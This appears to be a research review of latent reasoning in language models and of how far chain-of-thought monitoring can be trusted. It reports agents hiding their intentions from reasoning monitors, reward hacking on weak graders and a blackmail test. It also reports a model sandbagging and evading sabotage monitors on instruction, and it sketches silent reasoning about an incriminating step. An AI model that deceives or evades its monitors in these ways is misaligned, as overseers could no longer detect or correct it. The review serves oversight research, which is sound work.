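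The researchers also removed the most active word-linked directions throughout a text. These directions made up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Without them, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

The finding has held up so far. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) ran the same experiments on Qwen3.6-27B and two looped models, and found a workspace in all three. But "monologue" is misleading, because the lens gives a list of single words with no grammar. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers.

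De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared how often each tool named an unspoken concept in Qwen3.6-27B, using eight outputs per tool, or the lens's ten highest-scoring words at each layer:

| Tool | Unstated theme of a short passage | Unstated link in a factual question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Language Autoencoder | 48.0% | 81.5% |
| MAEM | 28.4% | 50.0% |
| Jacobian lens, eight layers | 15.7% | 41.3% |
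| Jacobian lens, one layer | 10.8% | 20.7% |
| Search of web text | 8.8% | 31.5% |

The autoencoder's lead may be smaller than it looks. It produced about four times as much text as the MAEM, so it had more chances to mention the right word. Both tools are also language models that could solve some of the puzzles themselves. One puzzle was to name a large mammal that rhymes with "chair" and appears on a state flag. A tool that recovered only the question from the activation could then work out "bear" itself, even if the original model had not. The Jacobian lens can't solve puzzles because it is a fixed matrix.

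The lens also provides separate evidence about awareness of testing. In the blackmail test, directions for "fake" and "fictional" were active in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before it wrote anything, and it never threatened blackmail. When Anthropic turned off these and similar directions, the model sometimes made the threat. So at least one Claude model had an internal state that affected its behavior in a test, but this doesn't show whether the state was a belief about being tested or a response to an unrealistic story.

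### From one state to a chain of steps

Accurate descriptions of two hidden states don't show how a model got from one to the other, just as bank balances of $500 on Monday and $400 on Friday don't show whether the owner made one payment or twenty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoders can't show how representations combine across layers or what method a model uses.

Mistakes also add up over a long chain. If a translator is right about each thought 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all of a six-thought chain right 53% of the time, but all of a 20-thought chain right only 12% of the time. Translation also takes a lot of compute. Anthropic's tool writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing 1,000 continuous thoughts would take about half a million tokens, even for a single layer.

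Wang and Reid's work on looped models is the most thorough test so far. They treated each use of a layer as a separate layer and fitted Jacobian lenses for different loops. In Ouro, a single lens aimed at the final output showed mostly punctuation for the first three loops, while lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed much more. When Ouro had to name the currency of the country shaped like a boot, these lenses showed words like "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" in the second. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared at the end of the second loop, but the answer didn't settle in the middle layers until the fourth. "Eighty" could be a rough estimate or the first word of "eighty-five".

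Huginn was more readable than the earlier study, which used simpler lenses, had suggested. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" appeared by the second or third loop and stayed readable through the last of the 16 loops. But each lens worked for only about two loops, so Wang and Reid needed a series of them.

Seeing "Tokyo" 16 times doesn't show whether Huginn worked out the answer early and stored it or recomputed it on every loop. Two tests by Wang and Reid showed that Huginn was recomputing it. Huginn receives a copy of the text on every loop, and when they cut this off from the eighth loop, the answer's typical rank among all tokens fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop. When they instead replaced the text with a similar question partway through, Huginn answered the new question in all 30 trials.

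The tools can also create false patterns. When Wang and Reid used only four lenses for Huginn's 16 loops, concepts seemed to build up over the loops. Most of this increase disappeared when they used a lens for every loop, because it had come from differences in how far each state was from the nearest lens's target.

Some models keep information in places these lenses don't cover. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026) studies a robot-control model with a separate recurrent memory, which it updates as it reads. When the instruction changed from one side to the other, this memory accounted for nearly all of the change in the model's actions. A standard Jacobian lens can't read the memory, and lenses built to read it failed their tests, ranking the side named in the instruction above the other in 60 to 85 of 150 cases, where chance would give 75.

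Trials on continuous thoughts have been small and informal. In *Cocoracle*, a project by the programmer syvb, a Coconut model based on a larger version of GPT-2 learned to add multi-digit numbers and then to answer questions about its own thoughts. It recovered the exact written step, such as "4+4=8 write 8", 6.9% of the time. The model solved only 45% of the sums when it did all its reasoning in continuous thoughts, so some of the thoughts may not have contained a correct step. Probes on a smaller version identified the first token of the written step every time, which suggests that the thoughts held more information than the model could put into words.

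The same programmer's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describe an oracle for a CODI model. The oracle's answers were mostly "coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, it tended to give the final answer. It had learned to find little else because its training tasks all involved the final answer.

Continuous thoughts are also harder to check than ordinary activations. A researcher can check a tool's claim about a text by reading the text, but a chain of continuous thoughts has no transcript to check against. A MAEM's passages might not help either, because a continuous thought could be a vector that no text produces. A low similarity score would at least reveal this mismatch, whereas a fluent description might hide it.

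Researchers would therefore have to test a translation of a whole chain by checking its predictions. If, according to the translation, the third thought contains 17 and the fifth depends on it, researchers can change the 17 to 18 and see whether the fifth thought changes as expected. Cywiński and colleagues' swaps in CODI came close to this, but they tested whether intermediate results affected the answer, not every link in the chain.

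In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes automating such tests on a large scale. He plans to train an AI to turn a question about a model into a short program that runs an experiment on the model. For example, to find out whether a model deliberately does worse when tested, the program would give it the same tasks with and without a label marking them as a safety evaluation, then compare the results. Running the program gives the AI a correct answer to learn from, so nobody has to label hidden states, and a person can rerun it to check the AI's conclusion. Such a program could also alter one continuous thought at a time and record which later ones change.

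## Can latent reasoning be trained to stay readable?

A translator built after training must work with whatever representations the model has developed. Developers could avoid part of this problem if, as a model learns to reason in vectors, they reward it for keeping those vectors easy to put into words. Several designs from 2026 do this. Few researchers have tested the harder question of whether the words describe what produced the answer.

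### One model that reasons and explains

In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to reason in latent space and to explain that reasoning in words. In their method, SELR ("self-explainable latent reasoning"), the model reads a question, feeds its final hidden state back in six times, as in Coconut, and then answers. To get an explanation, the researchers give the same model its six latent thoughts again, with an instruction to write out the reasoning they encode.

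Training minimizes the sum of two penalties:

*L* = *L*(answer) + *L*(explanation)

*L*(answer) = −(1/|*a*|) × log *p*(*a* | *q*, *z*)

*L*(explanation) = −(1/|*r*|) × log *p*(*r* | *z*)

Here *q* is the question, *z* the thoughts, *a* the correct answer and *r* a written solution from the training data. Dividing by the length of the text, |*a*| or |*r*|, keeps long solutions from dominating. Each penalty is small when the model gives the right text a high probability. The explanation term leaves out the question, so the model has to write the solution from the thoughts and can't solve the problem again.

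On GSM8k, a version of Llama 3.2-1B trained this way scored 35.0%. Adding an earlier training stage, in which each thought had to explain one step of the solution, raised the score to 42.5%. With the same base model, Coconut scored 30.8% and written reasoning scored 64.1%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining gap with written reasoning to length, since the written solutions ran to more than 150 tokens. When they cut the written reasoning off after six tokens, its score fell to 10.3%. But that model had never learned to reason in six tokens, so the drop is weak evidence about how well short written reasoning could do.

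The explanation penalty itself does not seem to reduce accuracy. Without it, the one-stage model scored 34.0% on GSM8k instead of 35.0%, and about six points lower on two other sets of word problems.

SELR did better on questions about images, where long written reasoning was less useful. With SELR, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 63.7% on six benchmarks, compared with 62.9% for the original model and 61.3% for a version trained to write out its reasoning. SELR took 0.81 seconds per question on math problems with pictures, compared with 1.64 seconds for the original model and 7.05 seconds for the version that wrote out its reasoning.

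The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate from 1 to 5 how closely each explanation for an image question matched a reference. A 3 means "somewhat related but with notable discrepancies", and a 4 means close with small differences. The reasoning portion averaged about 3.4, slightly better than the 3.2 for Heima, an earlier method that trains separate, larger models as decoders.

### A vocabulary of reasoning codes

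Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, replaced free vectors with a codebook, a fixed list of 10,000 vectors. In their method, Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), the model picks one entry at each step, much as it would pick a word.

To build the codebook, they turned about a million written solutions into pictures of text. An encoder designed for reading documents compresses each picture into a short series of vectors, using 8 to 20 times fewer vectors than the text has tokens. The system then replaces each vector *h* with the nearest codebook entry:

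*a* = the *k* that minimizes ‖*h* + *ε* − *c*ₖ‖

Here *c*ₖ is the *k*th entry and *ε* is random noise, which spreads the choices over more of the codebook. A decoder has to reconstruct the original text from the chosen entries alone. Training adjusts the encoder, codebook and decoder together to enable this reconstruction.

A language model then learns to use the codes in three stages. In the first, its own weights stay fixed while small connecting layers learn to convert codes into vectors it can read. In the second, it learns to produce a series of codes and then an answer. The decoder keeps training alongside it, but the decoder's errors don't change the language model. The third stage is reinforcement learning, with this reward:

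*R* = *R*(answer) + 0.25 × *R*(process) + 0.1 × *R*(format)

For the process reward, the decoder turns the codes into text. A frozen copy of the original model reads the question and this text, and the codes get the reward if the copy answers correctly. On GSM8k, this raised one model's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.3%, so training for readable reasoning again seemed to help. But if the frozen copy is good at school mathematics, it might answer correctly from the question even when the decoded text is wrong, and the codes would still get the reward.

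With Qwen3-4B, DLR scored 62.2% on GSM8k using an average of 6.5 codes, while written reasoning scored 83.1% using 120 tokens. On MATH-500, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 54.0% with about 30 codes and 69.4% with 311 written tokens. Reinforcement learning added about 15 points to DLR's GSM8k score, but the models that reasoned in writing were trained without it, so the real gap may be wider.

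Each code is a choice among 10,000 entries, so it carries at most 13.3 bits, slightly less than a GPT-2 token. DLR therefore gives up the extra capacity that is the usual argument for reasoning in vectors. At 6.5 codes per problem, the whole chain carries no more than about 86 bits. That is too few to encode a solution word for word, so the decoder probably has to fill in details that the codes don't specify.

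The published examples fit this explanation. In a problem about Eliza's overtime pay, the decoded text begins "Ethan has 40*10 = 400" and later refers to "they", though it correctly adds $60 of overtime. Another decoded text changes meters to miles, and a third changes Tom to Sarah partway through. Chang and colleagues consider such slips inconsequential because the arithmetic remains correct.

In one of the researchers' examples, the decoded explanation has no sensible connection to the model's answer. Carlos pays $90 to plant a lemon tree that grows 2,256,855 lemons a year, which he sells for $1.50 each. He makes a profit in the first year, and the model correctly answered 1. The decoded explanation multiplies 90 by $1.50 to get $135, then multiplies that by 12. The researchers attribute the mismatch to noise in the decoder. They may be right, but someone reading only the explanation couldn't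 tell whether the decoder or the model's reasoning was at fault.

On GSM8k, SELR and DLR both beat the latent methods they were compared with, but those comparisons left out the strongest figures for CODI. Zhao and colleagues excluded CODI because it has no way of explaining its thoughts. Chang and colleagues list it at 13.3% with Llama 3.2-1B, a figure from another group's work. CODI's own developers reported 55.6%:

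| Method on Llama 3.2-1B | GSM8k | Written reasoning in the same study |
|---|---|---|
| SELR | 42.5% | 64.1% |
| DLR | 43.4% | 54.1% |
| CODI | 55.6% | 61.6% |

The written-reasoning baselines differ by ten points, so comparisons across rows are rough. Still, both methods that train a decoder score well below CODI, which doesn't supervise its individual thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could often decode CODI's thoughts anyway.

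### Hiding safety reasoning from attackers

*Resolving the Security-Auditability Dilemma with Auditable Latent Chain-of-Thought Alignment* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for moving reasoning out of words. Some models write out why a request is dangerous before they respond, which makes them better at refusing. But an attacker who can read this reasoning learns why an attempt failed and can adjust the next one. In an initial experiment, adaptive attacks succeeded 76.3% of the time when the attacker could see the reasoning and 25.9% when it was hidden.

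Reasoning hidden from users stays in the model's context, so the model can still copy it into its answer. In one example, a model responding to a request about explosives generated the manufacturing method in its hidden reasoning, then repeated part of it in its refusal. When attacks on such a model succeeded, 68% of the harmful three-word sequences in its answers also appeared in its reasoning.

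Their method, ALCA, leaves ordinary reasoning in words and moves only the safety reasoning into vectors. After each step, a probe examines the model's hidden state and predicts whether the next step will concern safety. If so, the model produces six continuous thoughts instead of text. Training combines three penalties:

*L* = *L*(match) + *λ* × *L*(later text) + *β* × *L*(decode)

The first loss compares the last thought with the hidden state of a teacher model that has read the written version of the step, much as CODI's distillation does. The second keeps the later reasoning and the answer close to the training examples. The third penalizes the model if it can't reconstruct the written step from its thoughts. The model starts decoding only when it receives a particular learned vector as input. Users can't start decoding themselves because they can only type words.

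Across three models and four types of attack, ALCA cut the average success rate to 9.0%, compared with 58.2% with no defense and 21.7% with visible safety reasoning. Hiding the written reasoning from the attacker lowered the rate to 15.7%, so secrecy accounts for much of the improvement. When the attacker could see ALCA's decoded reasoning, the rate rose to 29.2%. ALCA handled 5.5 requests a second, compared with 2.9 when the model wrote out its safety reasoning and 6.6 with no defense, and GSM8k scores barely changed.

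To test the decoder, Wang and colleagues made the model write out its safety reasoning and compared this text with what the decoder produced from the model's latent reasoning in a normal run. The average similarity in meaning was 0.96 out of 1, so the decoded text resembles what the model would have written. But a decoder could also score well by producing the standard argument for refusing each type of request. The researchers acknowledge that the decoded text may differ from the model's "actual internal causal trace".

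### Explanations that did not cause the answer

All three decoders learn to reproduce text that a person or another model wrote, not to describe what the model itself did. They could learn to write what people expect to read, like the reporter in Christiano and colleagues' vault example.

In SELR, for example, the answer penalty includes the question, so the model can answer from the question without using its thoughts. The explanation penalty requires only that the thoughts encode a written solution. Both penalties could therefore be low even if the thoughts carried a good explanation that the model didn't use to reach its answer.

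In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a ship sails out at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 PM and returns at 6 miles per hour, and the model has to find how long the return takes. The steps in the decoded explanation are 4 − 1 = 3, 3 × 10 = 30 and 30 ÷ 6 = 5, which is correct, but the model answered 2.

They also had GPT-4o score, from 0 to 1, how well the explanations agreed with the model's answers to image questions. The best version averaged 0.53 when the answer was right and 0.24 when it was wrong. A mismatch could therefore warn readers that an answer may be wrong, but an explanation that doesn't fit the wrong answer can't show them where the reasoning failed.

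### Changing the thought and watching both outputs

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines a test for ordinary written explanations. Researchers change one factor in the prompt, then check whether the model's decision changes and whether its explanation mentions that factor. An explanation is faithful if it mentions the factor when, and only when, changing it changed the decision.

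To test latent reasoning, researchers would change the model's thoughts while keeping the question the same. For example, if a model answers the ship problem correctly, they could replace its thoughts with those from a version of the problem in which the ship returns at 10 miles per hour, so that the last step becomes 30 ÷ 10 = 3.

| Explanation ends in | Model answers | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
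| 3 | 3 | Both depend on the thoughts |
| 3 | 5 | The explanation describes thoughts that the answer doesn't use |
| 5 | 3 | The explanation misses something that affected the answer |
| 5 | 5 | Neither depends on what changed |

Even the first result isn't conclusive, because the thoughts might contain only the final number, with the decoder making up steps that lead to it. To test for this, researchers would also have to change an intermediate value. If they changed the distance from 30 to 60 miles, both the explanation and the answer should come to 10 hours.

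The SELR, DLR and ALCA papers don't include this test. Zhao and colleagues argue that the usual tests of written reasoning have no direct counterpart for continuous thoughts. Chang and colleagues made DLR stop after four codes, which lowered average accuracy by 12.4 points. This shows that the answer depends on the codes, but not that the decoded steps describe them correctly. Zhu and colleagues stated the same standard for Ouro, that changing an intermediate state should change the prediction accordingly. They said they could not manipulate the loops, so they examined the model's predictions after each loop instead.

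Other researchers have done half of the test, changing the thoughts and checking only the answer. Chang and colleagues did this in the earlier study of Coconut and CODI. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* ran models on one question with thoughts inserted from another. On arithmetic, the inserted thoughts moved Coconut's and CODI's outputs toward those for the question the thoughts came from, but on logic puzzles they had no effect.

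The same study shows why decoding alone isn't enough to tell how a model reasons. It included a control model whose "thoughts" were fixed learned tokens, with no hidden state fed back. Correct intermediate results appeared in the control's decoded states more often than in CODI's, yet it solved only 26.4% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 41.8% for CODI.

Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, made explainable thoughts one of the goals of their design. Their method, FLaRe, compresses the equations of a written solution into eight vectors, *z*. Training mixes these with random noise, *ε*:

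*z*ₜ = (1 − *t*) × *ε* + *t* × *z*

The model learns which way to move from any such mixture toward the solution. Given a new question, it starts from pure noise (*t* = 0), refines the noise in 20 steps and answers from the result. A separate decoder can turn that result into text. FLaRe reached 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning in a quarter of the time.

Ouali and colleagues count a thought as explainable only if the answer follows the decoded reasoning. FLaRe did better than earlier latent methods on their test of this, but its answers still didn't always match the decoded reasoning. In one version, the decoded text reached the right answer on 61.3% of GSM8k problems and the model on only 50.7%, so the model got at least a tenth of the problems wrong despite a correct explanation.

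They also found that storing text more exactly can make reasoning worse. Using 32 vectors instead of eight raised the share of solutions that the decoder could reproduce word for word from 96.8% to 99.4%, but cut the model's accuracy from 47.1% to 25.4%. The model has to generate the vectors from the question alone, so it has more to get right when they hold more detail.

### Keeping the reasoning in words

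Developers could instead limit how much a model can do between tokens. In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and colleagues propose teaching a model to end its forward pass early on tokens that are easy to predict. With fewer layers for hidden reasoning, the model would have to write more of its reasoning down. This would probably make its output longer, but *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor.

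Written reasoning can also stop being informative. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, describes agents that kept cheating but learned to hide their intentions when training relied too heavily on a monitor of their reasoning. It suggests that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not training directly against the monitor. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, judging only the outputs doesn't fully prevent this, because a model that learns to give safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Pressure to be brief can also make reasoning harder to interpret. In *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought*, a penalty on length led a model tracking coin flips to use abbreviations with more than one possible meaning.

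Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. The quantity they want to increase is the mutual information *I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*), which measures how much the reasoning *Z* reveals about the output *O* to someone who already knows the prompt *X*. To estimate it, they have the model attempt each prompt 16 times and score attempt *i* as follows:

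*Î*ᵢ = log *p*(*o*ᵢ | *z*ᵢ, *x*) − log [average over *k* of *p*(*o*ᵢ | *z*ₖ, *x*)]

The first term is high when the output is likely after its own reasoning, and the second is high when the output is also likely after the reasoning from the other attempts. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average across all 16, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. If the reasoning makes no difference, the score is zero. The researchers adjust the score for the output's length, cap it and add it to the task reward.

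They tested this reward in three settings where models could cheat. In one, a model had to write a program that passed two visible tests, so it could write code that handled only those cases. In another, the grader accepted any negative number as the answer to a mathematics problem. In the third, a model had to translate theorems into the proof-checking language Lean, but the grader checked only whether the result was valid Lean, so a trivial statement would pass. A second model read the reasoning and looked for cheating.

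In mathematics and Lean, the monitor became much less accurate even when training rewarded only the task. Rewarding models for satisfying the monitor made this worse. Adding the information reward kept the monitor accurate. Models stopped cheating in the programming task, never started in mathematics and cheated less in Lean. GPT-5.4-mini also rated how completely the reasoning explained the output, from 0 to 4:

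| Rewards during training | Programming | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Readability ratings were above 3.9 in every case, even when the reasoning left out most of what mattered. An explanation in ordinary words can therefore be easy to read but badly incomplete.

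It is uncertain how much training with the information reward reduces accuracy, if at all. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored 81.6% after training with the information reward and 91.4% after training with the task reward. But it scored 91.3% and 90.0% in two further runs with the information reward, where the prompt explained how the grader worked to encourage the model to cheat by copying its answer into its reasoning. With one of these prompts, 55% of the model's chains of thought contained the answer at least twice. Copying the answer did little to increase the information reward, because attempts at the same question often reach the same answer, and that reward depends only on what distinguishes one attempt from the others.

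The reward also doesn't favor plain English over a private code that only the model understands, because the score comes from the model's own probabilities. Anwar and colleagues generally did not see the model reason in such a code, but they say it is possible in principle. They also show that if it did, the best monitor would be a copy of the same model, because the copy could decode the reasoning.

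The formula doesn't require *Z* to be text, so developers could in principle apply it to latent thoughts. It would be useless for Coconut, which always produces the same thoughts for a given question and so would always score zero. FLaRe starts from different random noise on each attempt, so its thoughts vary and could earn the reward. That would reward the model for using its thoughts when it answers, which SELR's two penalties do not, but a decoder would still have to describe those thoughts correctly.

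## How much do leading models already reason outside their written text?

SELR, DLR and FLaRe are small research systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini still write out a chain of thought when a problem is hard. But they also do some reasoning that they don't write down, and in 2026 several groups tried to measure how much of it these models can do.

### What written reasoning leaves out

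A chain of thought is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning and can omit what decided the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favored answer A, and looked at the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

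Using a hint takes almost no work, though, so the models didn't need to write about it. Carrying out a complicated fraud would probably require them to write more of their reasoning down.

OpenAI later built a broader set of tests, which it introduced in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Some resemble the hint experiment. Researchers change something in the prompt, and a second model has to tell from the reasoning whether the change affected the answer. In others, the second model has to work out which method the first one used, or whether it cheated. The paper behind these tests, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean²:

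g-mean² = (share of bad cases it catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work. OpenAI found that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

Newer results are less reassuring. Claude Opus 4.6's activations suggested that it sometimes recognized a coding test without writing that it had. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did worse than earlier models on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests because its reasoning contained less evidence of misbehavior.

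### What researchers had asked developers to do

Korbak and colleagues warned in July 2025 that developers might lose the ability to monitor written reasoning. They asked developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results in new models' documentation, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. They listed latent reasoning as one threat, because a model that can reason in vectors may not need to put any of its thoughts into words.

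But the paper only asked developers to "consider the impact of development decisions" on monitorability. It did not call for a ban on latent reasoning, so a company could still accept some loss of monitorability if it thought the benefit was worth it. Its endorsers included Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, and several of its roughly forty authors later disagreed about Astra.

The industry adopted part of this program. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies, recommends published monitorability tests as an industry norm in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). Practice has been patchier. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four things for developers to report:

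- whether the reasoning reads naturally
- whether it is faithful
- how well monitors detect misbehavior from it
- how much it helps them compared with having no reasoning to read

An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them reported all four.

### The report about GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

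Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied the next day that the company cared deeply about monitoring written reasoning. He also said that the depth of computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4".

He did not deny that Astra uses loops. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thinks Astra is very likely looped, but points out that Pachocki's figure would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

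OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 did not give the model's number of layers, so Pachocki's ratio doesn't yield a layer count. *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) says frontier models have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra could have up to 200, about as many as each token passes through in the larger version of Ouro.

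If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra does not pass through thousands of layers between words, as a model with enough continuous thoughts could. The figure is weaker evidence that the loops make no difference. A modest increase in depth can matter a lot when a problem is just beyond what a model can do in one pass, as nested arithmetic was for the tiny models in the Ouro study.

### What OpenAI's tests found

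OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Its system card, which describes the model's safety tests, reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a second finding, that Astra was "significantly lower" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on full-context monitorability at most output lengths. A full-context monitor reads the model's actions as well as its reasoning. The gap appeared at most lengths, so it can't come only from Astra writing less.

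Astra also has much more control over what it writes. In one set of tests, OpenAI measured how often models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. With chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Six months earlier, OpenAI had reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, and had treated this as a reason for confidence in monitoring. A model that can't leave something out of its reasoning when asked would probably also struggle to hide it from a monitor.

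OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when researchers told it to evade its monitors, could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These results don't show how often Astra would try to evade monitors without being told to. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes OpenAI's finding that, in one test without such instructions, telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

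OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in a code inside ordinary text. When researchers gave Astra a secret mathematics problem to solve alongside its official task, a monitor looking for unrelated mathematics caught the model every time. OpenAI concludes that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, because a model would have to write out anything harder.

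That limit may restrict models less than it seems to, because a model might write down the innocent parts of a long task and work out only the incriminating part silently. A bookkeeper who plans to steal from a client can likewise do all the ordinary sums on paper and keep only the name of the receiving account in his head. OpenAI's mathematics test wouldn't detect a model doing this, because the forbidden part of that test was also the hard part.

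OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misbehavior with Astra. However, the number of flags depends on both how the model behaves and how much the monitor notices. If each model misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitor caught 90 cases from Sol but only 45 from Astra, flags would fall by half even though Astra misbehaved just as often. A drop in visibility that large seems unlikely because OpenAI's monitors can see actions as well as written reasoning, but a smaller drop could explain some of the improvement.

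### How hard a problem can a model solve without writing?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. In May 2026 it warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

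One of these properties is how much a model needs to write. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working, and rated each problem's difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had tested before could go beyond about six. These times measure only the difficulty of the problems, since the model itself answers almost at once.

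AISI had given a lower estimate of 30 minutes when Astra came out, and warned that even this might be too high if Astra's training data included similar problems. But a separate test on a wider range of tasks got a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("no-CoT" means without a chain of thought) puts the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set, so few tasks were hard enough to show the limit of its ability.

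That test set's developers predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra seems to have made most or all of that gain within five months.

This figure is better read as a rough guide to how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down, and only for mathematics and puzzles. The tests don't show how much Astra reasons silently when it is free to write, because it may write out steps it could do silently. Nobody has established that a model that can do 40 minutes of competition mathematics in its activations can also do that much planning for deception there.

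### Why better prediction makes writing less necessary

Loops are one possible reason for the jump. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines several others. It studies how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and the use of text written by other models each affect how well a model reasons without writing and how well it controls what it writes.

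| Change in development | Effect that OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Better prediction of text in pretraining | Better reasoning without writing |
| Some changes of architecture | Better reasoning without writing |
| Reinforcement learning | Can give more control over written reasoning |
| Training on text written by models | Can give more control over written reasoning |

The researchers call both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, because a model that could hide its reasoning might still write it all down. But they take the combined results as a sign that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

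The finding about reinforcement learning seems to conflict with OpenAI's own work from March, in which models had less control over their reasoning after more of this training. Both results could hold, because the finding is only about what reinforcement learning can do. The effect may depend on what the training rewards.

The finding about prediction matters most for the question of loops. OpenAI measures prediction by perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is:

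perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | all earlier tokens))

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave the token that actually came next. If a model gave the two tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity would be 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

Lower perplexity could bring better silent reasoning, because some tokens are hard to predict without calculation. Suppose a web page reads "The coat costs $80 after a 20% discount, so the full price was $". The next token is "100", and the page doesn't show the calculation. To predict "100" with confidence, the model has to find the answer within a single forward pass, because it can't write its own notes during pretraining. Ordinary text has many such places, including answer keys and invoice totals, and a model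 that improves at predicting them is in effect practicing mental arithmetic.

None of this requires loops. A model with a fixed number of layers can't take more steps in a row than those layers allow, but it can use them better. It can memorize that 7 × 8 × 9 is 504, which saves a multiplication. It can do steps in parallel that it used to do in sequence, and it can start on a problem while still reading the question, as Coconut seems to have done with its logic puzzles.

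It may also have layers to spare. Vegesna and Dahal note that many layers of a transformer typically contribute very little, and they propose a measure of how many really matter. They apply the logit lens after every layer to get a prediction, *q*ₗ, and compare it with the model's final prediction, *p*. The effective depth is the first layer at which the two are close:

*d* = the smallest *l* > *l*\* such that KL(*p* ‖ *q*ₗ) ≤ *ε*

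The layer *l*\* is where the two predictions differ most, and *ε* is a small threshold. If a 100-layer model's prediction has settled by layer 60, its effective depth is 60. A better-trained 100-layer model's prediction might not settle until layer 90, giving it 50% more steps before each word. Vegesna and Dahal call such measures imperfect, and the logit lens can give misleading results for early layers. But the example shows how silent reasoning could grow without changing a count of layers, like the one behind Pachocki's ratio.

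*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post from December 5, collects evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reliably do more reasoning without writing it down once their training is finished. Developers have spent years trying to lower perplexity, so on this account they make their models harder to monitor just by improving them. According to the post, changes in architecture, such as Astra's reported loops, can increase silent reasoning further.

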